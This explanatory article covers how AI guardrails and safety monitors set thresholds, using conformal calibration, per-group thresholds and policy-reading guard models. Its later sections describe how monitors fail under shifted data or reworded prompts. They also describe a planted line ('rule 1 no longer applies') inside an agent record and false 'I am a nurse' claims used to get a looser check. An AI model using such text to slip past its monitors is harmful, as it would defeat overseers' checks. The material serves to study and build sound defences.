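A hospital that can't quantify the harm of an overdose may still be able to decide that it will accept wrongly blocking 1% of acceptable replies. It could collect a sample of acceptable replies and set the threshold so that only 1% of them score higher. The guardrail might still block more than 1% of future acceptable replies, because the sample may differ from them by chance.

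Conformal calibration allows for this. The operator collects a calibration set of $n$ acceptable outputs that played no part in training the detector, and scores them all. For each new output, the guardrail then computes a conformal p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration outputs scoring at least as high}}{n+1}$$

Suppose the hospital has 999 acceptable calibration replies, and seven of them score at least as high as a new reply. Then $p = (1+7)/1000 = 0.008$, which is below the 1% target, so the guardrail flags the new reply. If ten had scored at least as high, $p$ would be 0.011 and the reply would pass. This is equivalent to flagging any reply that scores above the tenth-highest calibration reply, so the operator doesn't have to repeat the count each time.

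The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose the new reply is acceptable and differs from the calibration replies only by chance. It is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. Ties count against flagging, so they can only lower that chance. This assumes the replies are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the calibration replies and the new one together would not change their joint distribution. The guarantee holds however the scores are distributed and however good the detector is, and the calibration set doesn't need harmful examples.

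A 1% target requires at least 99 calibration replies, and a 0.1% target requires at least 999. With 99, a new reply that scores higher than all of them gets $p = 1/100$, exactly on the 1% target. With 98, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/99, or about 1.01%, so the guardrail could never flag anything.

A p-value of 0.008 means that acceptable replies rarely look this suspicious, not that the reply has a 0.8% chance of being acceptable. When violations are rare, most flagged replies may still be acceptable.

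The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 99 replies in the set, there is a 37% chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 1% and a 14% chance that it exceeds 2%. With 999, the chance that it exceeds 1.5% is only about 7%. The hospital checks every new reply against the same set, so an unlucky draw affects them all. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses this dependence and constructs stricter p-values whose guarantee applies to the calibration set actually drawn.

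### A comparison on email

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compares conformal calibration with three ordinary ways of setting a threshold for screening phishing and spam emails. The same statistics apply to a guardrail that checks a generative model's output, but the error rates could be quite different.

The researchers assembled 39,935 public emails and set aside 2,000 legitimate ones for conformal calibration and 7,991 of both kinds for testing. Three models scored how suspicious each email was: BERT, a small older language model trained for the task, and two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The target false-positive rate was 1%. The ordinary methods were a raw threshold tuned on separate validation emails, temperature scaling, and isotonic regression, which maps scores to probabilities using a step function that never decreases.

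| Scorer | Distinct scores | False positives, raw threshold | False positives, conformal | Recall, raw threshold | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

For Claude and GPT-4o, temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave exactly the same results as a threshold on the raw scores. Claude used only 11 distinct scores, such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.85. Temperature scaling changes these values but keeps their order, so a cut-off meant to catch the top 1% of legitimate emails still falls between the same two scores. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores but can't separate emails that share one. Rescaling matters when the operator calculates the threshold from how harmful each kind of error is, but not when they pick the cut-off that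 gives the desired rate.

The raw threshold's 4.0% false-positive rate for Claude is too high to be chance. At that rate, about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails would have reached the cut-off, but the target allowed only 17. More likely, the top-1% mark fell within a large group of tied scores and the software flagged them all. If so, much of the conformal method's advantage here came from handling ties carefully. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that a raw threshold chosen with knowledge of the test labels could match the conformal one exactly. Their method adds a way to find that threshold before deployment.

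GPT-4o produced only ten distinct scores, which were too coarse to give a false-positive rate close to 1%. Conformal calibration therefore chose a cut-off with a rate of 0.1%, and the system missed almost half of the unwanted emails. The researchers would reject the scorer at this setting. Running GPT-4o three times with some randomness and averaging the results produced 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%, with 0.5% false positives, but required three times as many model calls. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 80.0%, but the outcome for 17.2% of emails then depended on a random number, which would be hard to explain to someone whose email disappeared.

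The choice of method made much less difference with BERT's finer scores. If 2% of emails were unwanted, conformal calibration would cut wrong flags from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, a reduction of 25 (95% confidence interval 10 to 43).

Bista and colleagues also use the p-value to choose between four actions. Each limit in the last column applies to legitimate emails that receive the corresponding action or a stricter one.

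| P-value | Action | Limit on legitimate emails |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | Clear automatically | None |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.10 | Send to an analyst | 10% |
| Above 0.005, up to 0.01 | Send to a specialist | 1% |
| 0.005 or below | Block, with a way to undo it | 0.5% |

Even within these limits, a busy service could flag many legitimate emails. If it receives 50,000 emails a day and 1% are phishing, up to 4,950 legitimate ones could be escalated at least to an analyst, and nearly 250 of those could be blocked. Coarse scores can also give two limits the same cut-off, which leaves one action unused. GPT-4o's cut-off was the same for the 0.5% and 1% limits, so no test email would have gone to the specialist.

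### Checking a reply as the model writes it

If a guardrail checks each new piece of text as it appears, users don't have to wait for the finished reply. But every check adds another chance of a false alarm, just as a 1% rate per reply grew to 40% over the 50-reply conversation.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) solves this by calibrating on whole sequences. Its monitor receives a safety score after every step (a word fragment, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation) and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below one fixed threshold. During calibration, a safe sequence counts as a false alarm if its score falls below the threshold at any point. With 999 safe sequences and a 1% false-alarm target, the operator can use the highest threshold at which at most nine of them cause false alarms, because (9 + 1)/1000 = 1%.

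This controls the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets. The researchers also tested a stricter version that keeps the rate within the target with high probability, for example for 95% of possible calibration sets. By an exact binomial calculation, at most four of the 999 safe sequences could then set off an alarm, and the minimum calibration set for a 1% target would rise from 99 to 299. Schirmer and colleagues use a more cautious formula. The stricter version has a less sensitive threshold and so misses more unsafe sequences, but they suggest it where a single violation would be serious and the operator has enough examples.

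The mathematics experiments used step-by-step solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and from the smaller Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. Each solution was monitored as it progressed. The harmful-content experiments used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model, scored by Llama Guard, and single exchanges from the FineHarm dataset, scored by a small model trained on that dataset. The competing method was a sequential hypothesis test, which builds up evidence over the steps and needs a separately trained estimator for each step.

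Both versions of the single threshold kept false alarms within their targets, whereas one of the two sequential tests exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. A sequential test caught the largest number of harmful conversations, while the single threshold caught the most failures in FineHarm. The single threshold also raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through a wrong solution in mathematics. The comparison of speed may slightly favor the single threshold, because each method's average delay includes only the failures it caught. The sequential tests caught more failures in mathematics, and the extra ones may have been harder to spot early.

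The choice of signal mattered more than the choice of method. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful text in FineHarm but less than 80% in the conversations scored by Llama Guard. Those datasets differ in other ways, so a test on Mistral's solutions to mathematics problems gives a clearer comparison. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions when they used a separate checking model, but only about half when they used Mistral's confidence in its own words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the quality of the signal limits how well a monitor can perform, and that calibration can't make up for a weak signal.

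### Recall needs its own guarantee

A limit on false positives doesn't guarantee that a guardrail will catch any violations. A detector that assigned random scores could meet a 1% false-positive target and catch only 1% of violations.

Schirmer and colleagues show that an operator can instead use unsafe examples to calibrate for missed detections. The hospital might want its guardrail to miss at most one dosing error in ten. If the threshold catches every known error in the calibration set, nine errors are enough to meet that target on average over calibration sets, but the hospital would need 29 to meet it with 95% confidence. Collecting these examples may be the difficult part, since serious errors are rare and an expert must confirm each one.

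The hospital can set either rate this way, but the detector then determines the other. In the researchers' tests on mathematics, strict limits on missed errors led to many false alarms. If no threshold meets both targets, the hospital needs a better detector or a looser target.

Another possible guarantee is that at most a set share of the outputs that get through, such as 5%, are wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum share of outputs a system must withhold to meet such a guarantee. If a share $\mu$ of all outputs is wrong and the target is $\alpha$, that minimum is $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$. With 20% wrong and a 5% target, it is about 16%, and only a detector that ranks every wrong output above every right one could meet the target by withholding so few.

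### When new outputs differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, which an operator can break without changing the threshold. Bista and colleagues show that if the distribution of acceptable outputs shifts by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the false-positive rate can rise to at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$. If 5% of the health chatbot's acceptable replies became a kind that was missing from the calibration set, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate would guarantee only a rate of at most 6%.

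They also calibrated each scorer on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another. BERT, calibrated on Enron emails and tested on the SpamAssassin collection, wrongly flagged 2.1%, twice the target. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1.7% in the opposite direction, while Claude stayed below 1% in both directions. When BERT's calibration emails also came from SpamAssassin, it wrongly flagged 1.1%, so the change of source added only about eight wrong flags among 801 emails.

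Thresholds did worse after larger changes in the data. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* reports that thresholds set on one dataset missed their risk target in 14 of 16 transfers to another. These transfers involved structured tasks, such as extracting names from text, in cases where the model's ordinary error rate was already above the target.

Changing the prompt can break a threshold's guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a threshold set under the default prompt to keep the risk of error within 10%. The risk was 7.8% with a more formal wording, but 20.3% with a prompt that asked the model to reason first. Recalculating the threshold for that prompt brought the risk down to 6.7%. Hu found that even swapping the letters A and B, which stood for "flag" and "do not flag", reversed the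 balance between false alarms and misses in four of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The prompt is part of the detector, so the operator has to finalize it before calibrating the threshold.

Xiao (2026) reports a striking failure in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*. The detector compares an email assistant's reply with earlier emails and flags heavy overlap. Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score among 192 legitimate calibration replies, equivalent to a conformal rule with a target of about 2.1%. None of the calibration replies set off an alert. Xiao then tested 192 new legitimate replies from each of two OpenAI models. The four tasks, which included quoting an email and reusing a template, stayed the same, but the requests were reworded and the source emails had a new format.

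If the new replies had been exchangeable with the old ones, the detector should have flagged about four of them at most, on average. It flagged 15 replies from GPT-6 Luna (7.8%) and 69 from GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9%). Sol probably had more replies flagged because it followed instructions better. It completed 188 of the 192 tasks, compared with Luna's 122, and the detector can't distinguish requested copying from unwanted copying. In an earlier experiment with unchanged request templates, the calibrated threshold had produced no false alerts on new replies. Because Xiao changed the wording and format together, it's unclear from the study which mattered more.

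The size of the calibration set was also misleading. Its 192 replies came from 24 request templates, with eight source emails for each. As evidence about new templates, the set is closer to 24 examples than to 192, and 24 examples can't support a target below 4%. The hospital would have the same problem if its 999 acceptable replies all came from a dozen common questions.

A detector that learns only from safe data is especially prone to flagging harmless text, because it scores anything unfamiliar as suspicious. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built detectors of this kind from the internal activity of six language models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of familiar safe data. On two kinds of harmless text that were new to the detectors, everyday sentence completions and helpful conversations, the same thresholds flagged between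 12% and 92%, depending on the model.

The way an operator collects examples can break exchangeability from the start. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed-legitimate emails are not a random sample, since they come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews and customers' reports. If the hospital builds its calibration set from replies that an earlier version of the guardrail let through, the acceptable replies with the highest scores will be missing. The new threshold will then be too low, and the guardrail will block more than 1% of acceptable replies. A random sample of everything the model wrote, including what the guardrail blocked, avoids this bias.

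Before launch, the hospital can keep whole groups of questions out of the calibration set, as Xiao did, for instance every question about one ward. If the guardrail flags far more than 1% of the acceptable replies in those groups, the hospital can expect it to flag too many acceptable replies whenever users ask a new kind of question.

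## Should different users and tasks have different thresholds?

A threshold can meet its target for wrong blocks across all traffic and still miss it badly for one group of users. Suppose 90% of the health chatbot's acceptable replies are general chat with the public and 10% are clinical answers for nurses and doctors. With one threshold for everybody, the guardrail wrongly blocks 0.2% of the general replies and 8.2% of the clinical ones, which tend to score higher because they mention doses and overdoses. The pooled rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 8.2% = 1.0%, which is on target, even though acceptable replies to clinicians are blocked 41 times as often as those to the public.

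The table shows what would happen to a million acceptable replies if the hospital set a separate threshold for each group, with a 1% target for both.

| | Acceptable replies | Wrong blocks, one threshold | Wrong blocks, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 900,000 | 1,800 (0.2%) | 9,000 (1%) |
| Clinical | 100,000 | 8,200 (8.2%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | 10,000 (1%) |

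The total stays the same, but 7,200 wrong blocks move from clinicians to the public. The clinical threshold has to rise, so the guardrail misses more bad clinical replies, while the general threshold falls, so it catches more bad general ones. The hospital can set a different target for each group. If it left the public's wrong-block rate at 0.2% and lowered only the clinicians' rate to 1%, total wrong blocks would fall to 2,800, and the only downside would be extra misses in clinical replies.

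### Calibrating within groups

The standard method is Mondrian, or group-conditional, conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes. The operator writes a rule that puts every case into exactly one group. The guardrail then compares each reply only with calibration replies from the same group to compute its conformal p-value.

Suppose the hospital has 999 calibration replies, 900 general and 99 clinical. A new clinical reply gets a high score, and only seven calibration replies score at least as high, all of them clinical. A guardrail with a 1% target flags the reply if it uses the whole set, where p = 8/1000 = 0.8%, but the reply passes if the guardrail uses only the clinical replies, where p = 8/100 = 8%.

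The guarantee follows from applying the earlier ranking argument within each group. If acceptable clinical replies are exchangeable with the clinical calibration set, the guardrail wrongly flags at most 1% of them on average over calibration sets. The same holds for general replies and their calibration set. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends this to other measures of error and lets each group have its own target. Each group's threshold depends only on that group's calibration data, so the hospital can recalibrate for one ward without changing the thresholds for the others.

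Group thresholds also protect against changes in the mix of traffic. If clinical replies grew from 10% to 30% of the total, the single threshold's pooled false-positive rate would rise from 1.0% to 2.6%, even though neither kind of reply had changed. With separate thresholds, the rate for each kind of reply would stay the same.

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires a lot of labelled data. Twenty tasks in five languages make 100 groups, and a 1% target requires at least 99 acceptable calibration replies in each, or 9,900 in total. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) suggests about 100 examples per group for a stable threshold. That may be enough for a 10% target, but it is too few for 1%. With 99 examples each, about 14 of the 100 groups would have true false-positive rates above 2% by chance, and one or two would be above 4%. With 999 each, the rates would vary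 much less, but clinicians would have to label 99,900 replies, which would take 1,665 hours at a minute per reply.

Guardrails don't work for very small groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) applies the method to survey responses, with 32 calibration examples in the smallest group and 355 in the largest. A guardrail with a 1% target could never flag anything in a group with 32 examples.

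Finding out whether groups need separate thresholds also takes a lot of data. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter* (2026) audits a moderation system that wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items whose language was unknown and 4 of 46 safe English items. The gap is 8 percentage points, but a test on so few items had only an 11% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The difference would have to be 36 to 41 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting that a system wrongly flags 2% of one group's replies and 1% of another's, a hospital would need about 2,300 acceptable replies from each group.

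### Making do with fewer examples

The simplest way to reduce the number of groups is to merge similar ones. The hospital could pool the five languages within each task, which leaves 20 groups. As *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* points out, the guarantee then applies to the merged group as a whole and no longer to each of the original groups. The original problem can therefore recur on a smaller scale. If most dosing questions are in English, the guardrail could meet its target for dosing while blocking far too many replies in Pashto.

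Another option is to guarantee the rate for each task and each language, but not for every combination, which makes 25 overlapping groups instead of 100 separate ones. The guardrail can compute two p-values for each reply, one against replies for the same task and one against replies in the same language, and flag the reply only if both are at or below 1%. Requiring both can't add wrong flags, so both guarantees still hold, but the guardrail will catch fewer violations. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers a more general way to calibrate for overlapping groups.

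The hospital could also keep all its calibration replies but give more weight to those that resemble the present case. With weight $w_i$ for calibration reply $i$, score $s_i$, and weight $w$ and score $s$ for the new reply, the p-value becomes

$$p = \frac{w + \sum_{i:\,s_i \ge s} w_i}{w + \sum_i w_i}$$

In the example above, the hospital could give a weight of 1 to each of the 99 clinical replies and the new one, and a weight of 0.1 to each of the 900 general replies. The p-value is then 8/190, or 4.2%, so the clinical reply still passes. The hospital also uses some information from the general replies, which it would ignore if it kept the groups separate.

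The 1% guarantee holds if each weight is proportional to how much more common that kind of reply is in the new traffic than in the calibration set, but the right weights are hard to know. *KMM-CP* (2026) estimates them by matching the calibration examples to the new cases. The guarantee doesn't automatically hold for weights based on a general impression of similarity, and a similarity measure may pick up the wrong features. For example, two replies about paracetamol can look almost identical even though one is for a toddler and the other for an adult.

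*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) cites proofs that it is impossible to give every input its own guarantee without assumptions about how the data are distributed. If a question has never been asked before, its acceptable replies might all score very high, and no amount of data about other questions can rule that out. To keep the false-positive rate for this question at 1% whatever its replies look like, the guardrail could give no score more than a 1% chance of being flagged, so it would also catch at most 1% of the bad replies. A guarantee for every ward is therefore possible, but a useful guarantee for every individual question needs further assumptions, such as that similar questions produce similar scores.

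### Thresholds that change as a task unfolds

The right threshold may also vary within a single reply or task. Robotics research has developed this idea the most, because a robot's failure score often drifts up or down during a run even when nothing is wrong.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, describe a time-varying threshold built from successful runs. They study models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The threshold itself comes from *SAFE* (2025), an earlier failure detector, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) spells out some of the steps. The operator first scores every step of a set of successful runs and pads the shorter runs by repeating their final score. One part of the set gives the average score at each step, $\mu_t$, and a measure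 of the usual spread, $\sigma_t$. For each run in the other part, the operator finds the largest deviation above the average, measured in units of the spread. A high quantile of these largest deviations, $h$, then fixes the threshold at every step:

$$\text{threshold}_t = \mu_t + h\,\sigma_t$$

Suppose $h$ is 3. If successful runs average 0.2 at step 5 with a spread of 0.05, the threshold there is 0.35. If they average 0.5 at step 50 with a spread of 0.1, the threshold is 0.8. A score of 0.6 would raise an alarm at step 5 but not at step 50.

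A run crosses this line somewhere only if its largest deviation exceeds $h$, so the method reduces each run to one number. The usual ranking argument then limits the share of successful runs that raise any alarm, provided new runs are exchangeable with the old ones. When Podolinsky and colleagues set a 20% target in simulation, the band raised false alarms on 18.0% of successful runs of familiar tasks and 30.7% of successful runs of unfamiliar tasks.

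A constant threshold, set from each successful run's highest score, gave 19.2% and 37.2%, so the band coped somewhat better with unfamiliar tasks. But a threshold that follows the ordinary course of a run does not necessarily detect failures better. On familiar tasks, the band caught only 54% of failures by the time they became apparent, compared with 73% for the constant threshold. The researchers designed their probe to work with a constant threshold, which may explain part of the difference.

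The same ranking argument would apply to text, with acceptable replies in place of successful runs and sentences in place of steps. Schirmer and colleagues use a constant threshold for unfinished replies, as described in the last section. They acknowledge that scores may depend on the step but leave per-step thresholds to future work.

The harder part is finding a way to line up different replies for comparison. A robot that repeats a task tends to reach for the object at about the same point each time, but the twelfth sentence of a reply about fever has little in common with the twelfth sentence of a reply about asthma. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) lines up robot runs by elapsed time, share of the run completed or stage. For a chatbot, the share completed is unknown until the model stops writing. Stages seem more promising, since software could distinguish the opening of a reply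 from a dose or a recommendation to see a doctor.

If the guardrail checks only finished replies, the operator can set thresholds by reply length. *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control* (2026) found that when time-series segments of all lengths shared a single threshold, the false-alarm rate varied with segment length. Calibrating separately for each length brought the rate back to its target. A hospital could likewise calibrate separate thresholds for short and long replies.

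Length can also make a useless detector look good. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms for replies that get stuck repeating themselves. These replies all run to the maximum length, so an alarm that fires only at that limit separates them from healthy replies almost perfectly, but always too late to help. Detectors that read the model's internal activity did better, even with a constant threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of healthy replies. For two of the three models, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 word fragments before the repetition began. An operator who tries thresholds that vary over a reply should therefore measure when the alarms come as well as how many are right.

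### Is it fair to be stricter with some people?

The operator usually knows the task, and software can usually detect the language. Thresholds that depend on who the user is are more contentious. The argument for them starts with evidence that a single threshold already affects people unequally.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 requests for images in five dialects of English. One harmless request, for a photograph of an unmade bed, scored 0.07 for toxicity in standard American English on a filter called NSFW-T. In African American Vernacular English (AAVE), the same request scored 0.69, well above the cut-off of 0.5. Over the whole set, the filter's results in three varieties were:

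| | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 71.6% |
| AAVE | 32.4% | 88.1% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% |

A language model wrote the requests in imitated dialect, and real speakers may write differently. But translating the requests back into standard English showed that their meaning had barely changed, and random typos that changed the text to a similar degree didn't account for the effect.

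The figures for AAVE look much like a shift in the threshold. Both rates rise by about 17 points, so a higher threshold could plausibly bring both back to about the level for standard English. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in software that recognises speakers by voice, where unfamiliar accents damage the calibration of the scores far more than their ranking. Separate thresholds reduce wrongful rejections there without changing the model.

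In Chicano English, by contrast, false positives rise by 28 points and recall by less than 5, so the filter is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A threshold high enough to bring false positives back to 15.6% would probably catch a smaller share of harmful requests than in standard English. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found a comparable problem in five commercial moderation services, which often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, but missed too much hate speech that contained no obvious slur. Raising a threshold would reduce the wrongful flags but let more hate speech through.

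It is also unclear what a fair threshold should equalise. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), a study of software that detects faked voices, tries separate thresholds for men and women that equalise false positives, recall or the overall share flagged. These goals can conflict. Suppose the health chatbot's guardrail has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate for two groups, but 0.1% of replies are bad in the first group and 1% in the second. About 8% of blocks are right in the first group and 48% in the second, so people in the first group have much more reason to distrust a block, despite the equal error rates.

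Critics can also object that two people should not get different answers when their replies have the same score. A defender of group thresholds can respond that a score has no value in itself, and that the two requests for an unmade bed were the same request. This defense is convincing when the operator knows how the detector distorts the scores. It is weaker when software must guess the trait that sets the threshold. If the software misidentifies a user's dialect, that user gets a threshold meant for another group. Guessing dialect also means that the operator infers something close to ethnicity from private messages.

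Statistical methods can take account of uncertainty about which group a user belongs to, but they can't correct wrong guesses. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* allows fractional membership, so a user with an estimated 70% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member. The resulting guarantee applies to an average weighted by these estimates, so it gives no special protection to members whom the software routinely fails to recognise. Declining to guess doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because a model can react to dialect without being told who the user is. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, in which language models portrayed African Americans fairly positively when race was named but judged them negatively when only dialect implied it.

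A false claim causes the opposite problem. If typing "I am a nurse" were enough to get the clinical threshold, anyone could get the looser check, and the extra misses that the hospital accepted for trained staff would reach the public. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained to disregard such statements. The same claims of authority were attached to harmful and harmless training examples, so the model could not use the claims to tell them apart. This protects against impostors, but real nurses would still need a staff login to get the clinical threshold.

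The dialect penalty can be removed without knowing who the user is. When Kim and colleagues retrained the filter on equal numbers of examples from all six varieties of English, the penalty disappeared. Drawing equally from each variety during training gave most of the benefit even when the collection was unbalanced, which matters because examples of some dialects are scarce. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a similar problem with languages. An early version of the model, whose translated training examples were all harmful, rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The remedy was to translate harmless examples as well.

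Retraining the detector is the better first step when it reacts to how people write. The hospital would still need dialect labels to check that retraining had worked, but only on test data, where a wrongly guessed label would slightly distort a measurement without blocking anyone's reply. Separate thresholds make more sense for signed-in staff, tasks and languages, provided each group has enough labelled replies.

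## Can a guard model apply rules written after it was trained?

Changing a guardrail's threshold changes how readily it acts, but not what kinds of content it can detect. A detector trained to score violence won't identify a dose worked out from body weight, whatever cut-off is used. When the hospital adds a rule about doses, it needs either a guard model that can apply the rule from its text or examples to train a new detector. Some guard models can now apply new rules, but they still miss many violations of rules unrelated to ordinary harms.

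Early guard models came with a fixed list of harms. Meta trained the original Llama Guard (2023) to recognise violence, sexual content, self-harm and similar categories. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), an operator can exempt one of Llama Guard's 14 categories, but larger changes require retraining. Operators can also describe new categories in the prompt, although Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, note that this works poorly for rules unrelated to toxic content. They give the example of Air Canada, which had to honour a refund that its chatbot had offered by mistake, an error that no general list of harms would include.

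### One reply under two policies

Newer guard models read the deployment's policy each time they check a text. Suppose the health chatbot replies, "At 12 kg, 15 mg per kg comes to 180 mg. Give no more than four doses in 24 hours." The hospital's software picks the policy based on who has signed in, and the guard receives the following input.

| | Public chatbot | Nurses' chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Task | List every rule that the reply breaks | List every rule that the reply breaks |
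| Rule 1 | Do not work out a dose from body weight. | Any dose worked out from body weight must come with a daily maximum. |
| Rule 2 | Do not recommend a brand. | Do not recommend a brand. |
| Text to judge | The question and the reply | The same question and reply |
| Correct verdict | Unsafe, rule 1 | Safe |

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar layout to judge AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Its subtitle, "An Adaptive Guard Model with User-Defined Policies", distinguishes it from another 2026 paper with the same main title. The policy goes in the part of the prompt reserved for the operator's instructions, and the record of what the agent did goes between markers as untrusted evidence. If the record contains the sentence "rule 1 no longer applies", the guard should judge that sentence rather than follow it. The guard then writes a short analysis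 and lists the broken rules.

Small differences in a rule's wording can change the right verdict. An agent that tries and fails to delete a file has broken a rule against attempting deletions but not a rule against completing them.

### Training on 40,000 policies

A guard model trained on ordinary safety data can learn to ignore the policy. If every violent example is labelled "unsafe", the model can classify them all correctly by recognising violence, without using the policy.

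Hoover and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a wide variety of policies. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models, and combined and reworded them into 40,000 policies. A typical rule was "Do not give discounts". Most policies had a few rules, but some had dozens.

Small OpenAI models then wrote conversations between invented users and the chatbots of invented companies. Each user had an age, a job and a personality, and in some conversations the user tried to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule. Because language models have difficulty judging a whole policy at once, GPT-4o checked each conversation against one rule at a time and labelled it a violation if it broke any rule. People who reviewed 743 of the longer and harder examples agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

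The researchers called the collection DynaBench and the guard they trained on it DynaGuard. People sketched each situation in the test set of 543 conversations, and language models helped write the dialogue. None of the test rules appears in the training set. The table gives F1 scores.

| | Average of six ordinary safety tests | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1% | 13.1% |
| WildGuard | 80.0% | 20.9% |
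| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (general model) | 68.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini (general model) | 76.9% | 70.1% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 81.1% | 73.1% |

If nearly all of Llama Guard 3's flags were right, an F1 of 13.1% means that it caught only about 7% of the violations. The test used it in a way it wasn't designed for, because the researchers had to fit each policy into a single extra category called "Policy Violations". But the general models, which had no special training as guards, did far better.

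Most of the difference comes from the training data. Training Qwen3-4B, a small general model, on ordinary safety data raised its DynaBench score only from 26.7% to 33.3%, whereas training it on DynaBench data raised the score to 75.4%. The DynaBench data also raised its score on the WildGuard safety test from 41.0% to 68.0%, even though the data included no list of harms.

A guard's explanation of how a reply broke a rule can also help a model correct that reply. Hoover and colleagues sent DynaGuard's explanations to a small chat model that had failed to follow instructions, and let it try again. The chat model's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. It didn't improve when they replaced DynaGuard with any of three older guards.

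### Deleting the broken rule

A guard can score well on new rules without relying much on their text. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the policy, and asking the guard again. The right verdict was now "safe", but DynaGuard 8B switched to it in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half the size, switched in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. If the hospital withdrew its rule about body weight, a guard that behaved like DynaGuard might keep blocking weight-based doses.

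When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, though, all three models called nearly everything safe, so DynaGuard isn't flagging from memory alone. Perhaps it flags any conversation that looks like something a company would forbid, as long as it is given a list of rules, whatever they say. Labelling errors may also explain some of the failures, because a conversation that broke a second, unlabelled rule should still be flagged.

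Shuffling the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy on another dataset from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed between 77% and 78%. The order of the rules shouldn't matter either, just as the harmless documents in She and colleagues' experiments shouldn't have reversed guards' verdicts. Li and colleagues were developing a competing guard, so they had an interest in finding these faults, but any operator could repeat both of their tests in an afternoon.

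### Training on altered rules

*SingGuard* (2026), by a team at Ant Group, describes a remedy for the shortcut. The developers show the model the same content under several policies and recompute the correct label for each one. Suppose one training example is a graphic account of a stabbing, which the standard rules forbid.

| Rules shown to the guard | Correct label |
|---|---|
| All the standard rules | Unsafe |
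| Some of the rules, without the one on violence | Safe |
| Only the rule on violence | Unsafe |
| The rule on violence, reworded and merged with another | Unsafe |
| The rule on violence, with an exception for news reports | Safe |

A model that has learned to label every stabbing unsafe gets two of these wrong. The developers also vary the titles, numbering and length of the rules so that the model can't rely on a rule's usual position or name. Besides adding exceptions, they widen and narrow rules, and change how much evidence a rule requires and which rule takes priority.

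Next, a language model writes rules outside the standard list, such as a ban on certain health or financial advice, and proposes a label for the example under each rule. Other models check that each new rule is general, isn't a duplicate and applies to the content. If the rule and label don't agree, the developers discard the example or rewrite the rule. For more than a million examples, a larger model also writes out its reasoning, marking each rule as broken, not broken or not applicable.

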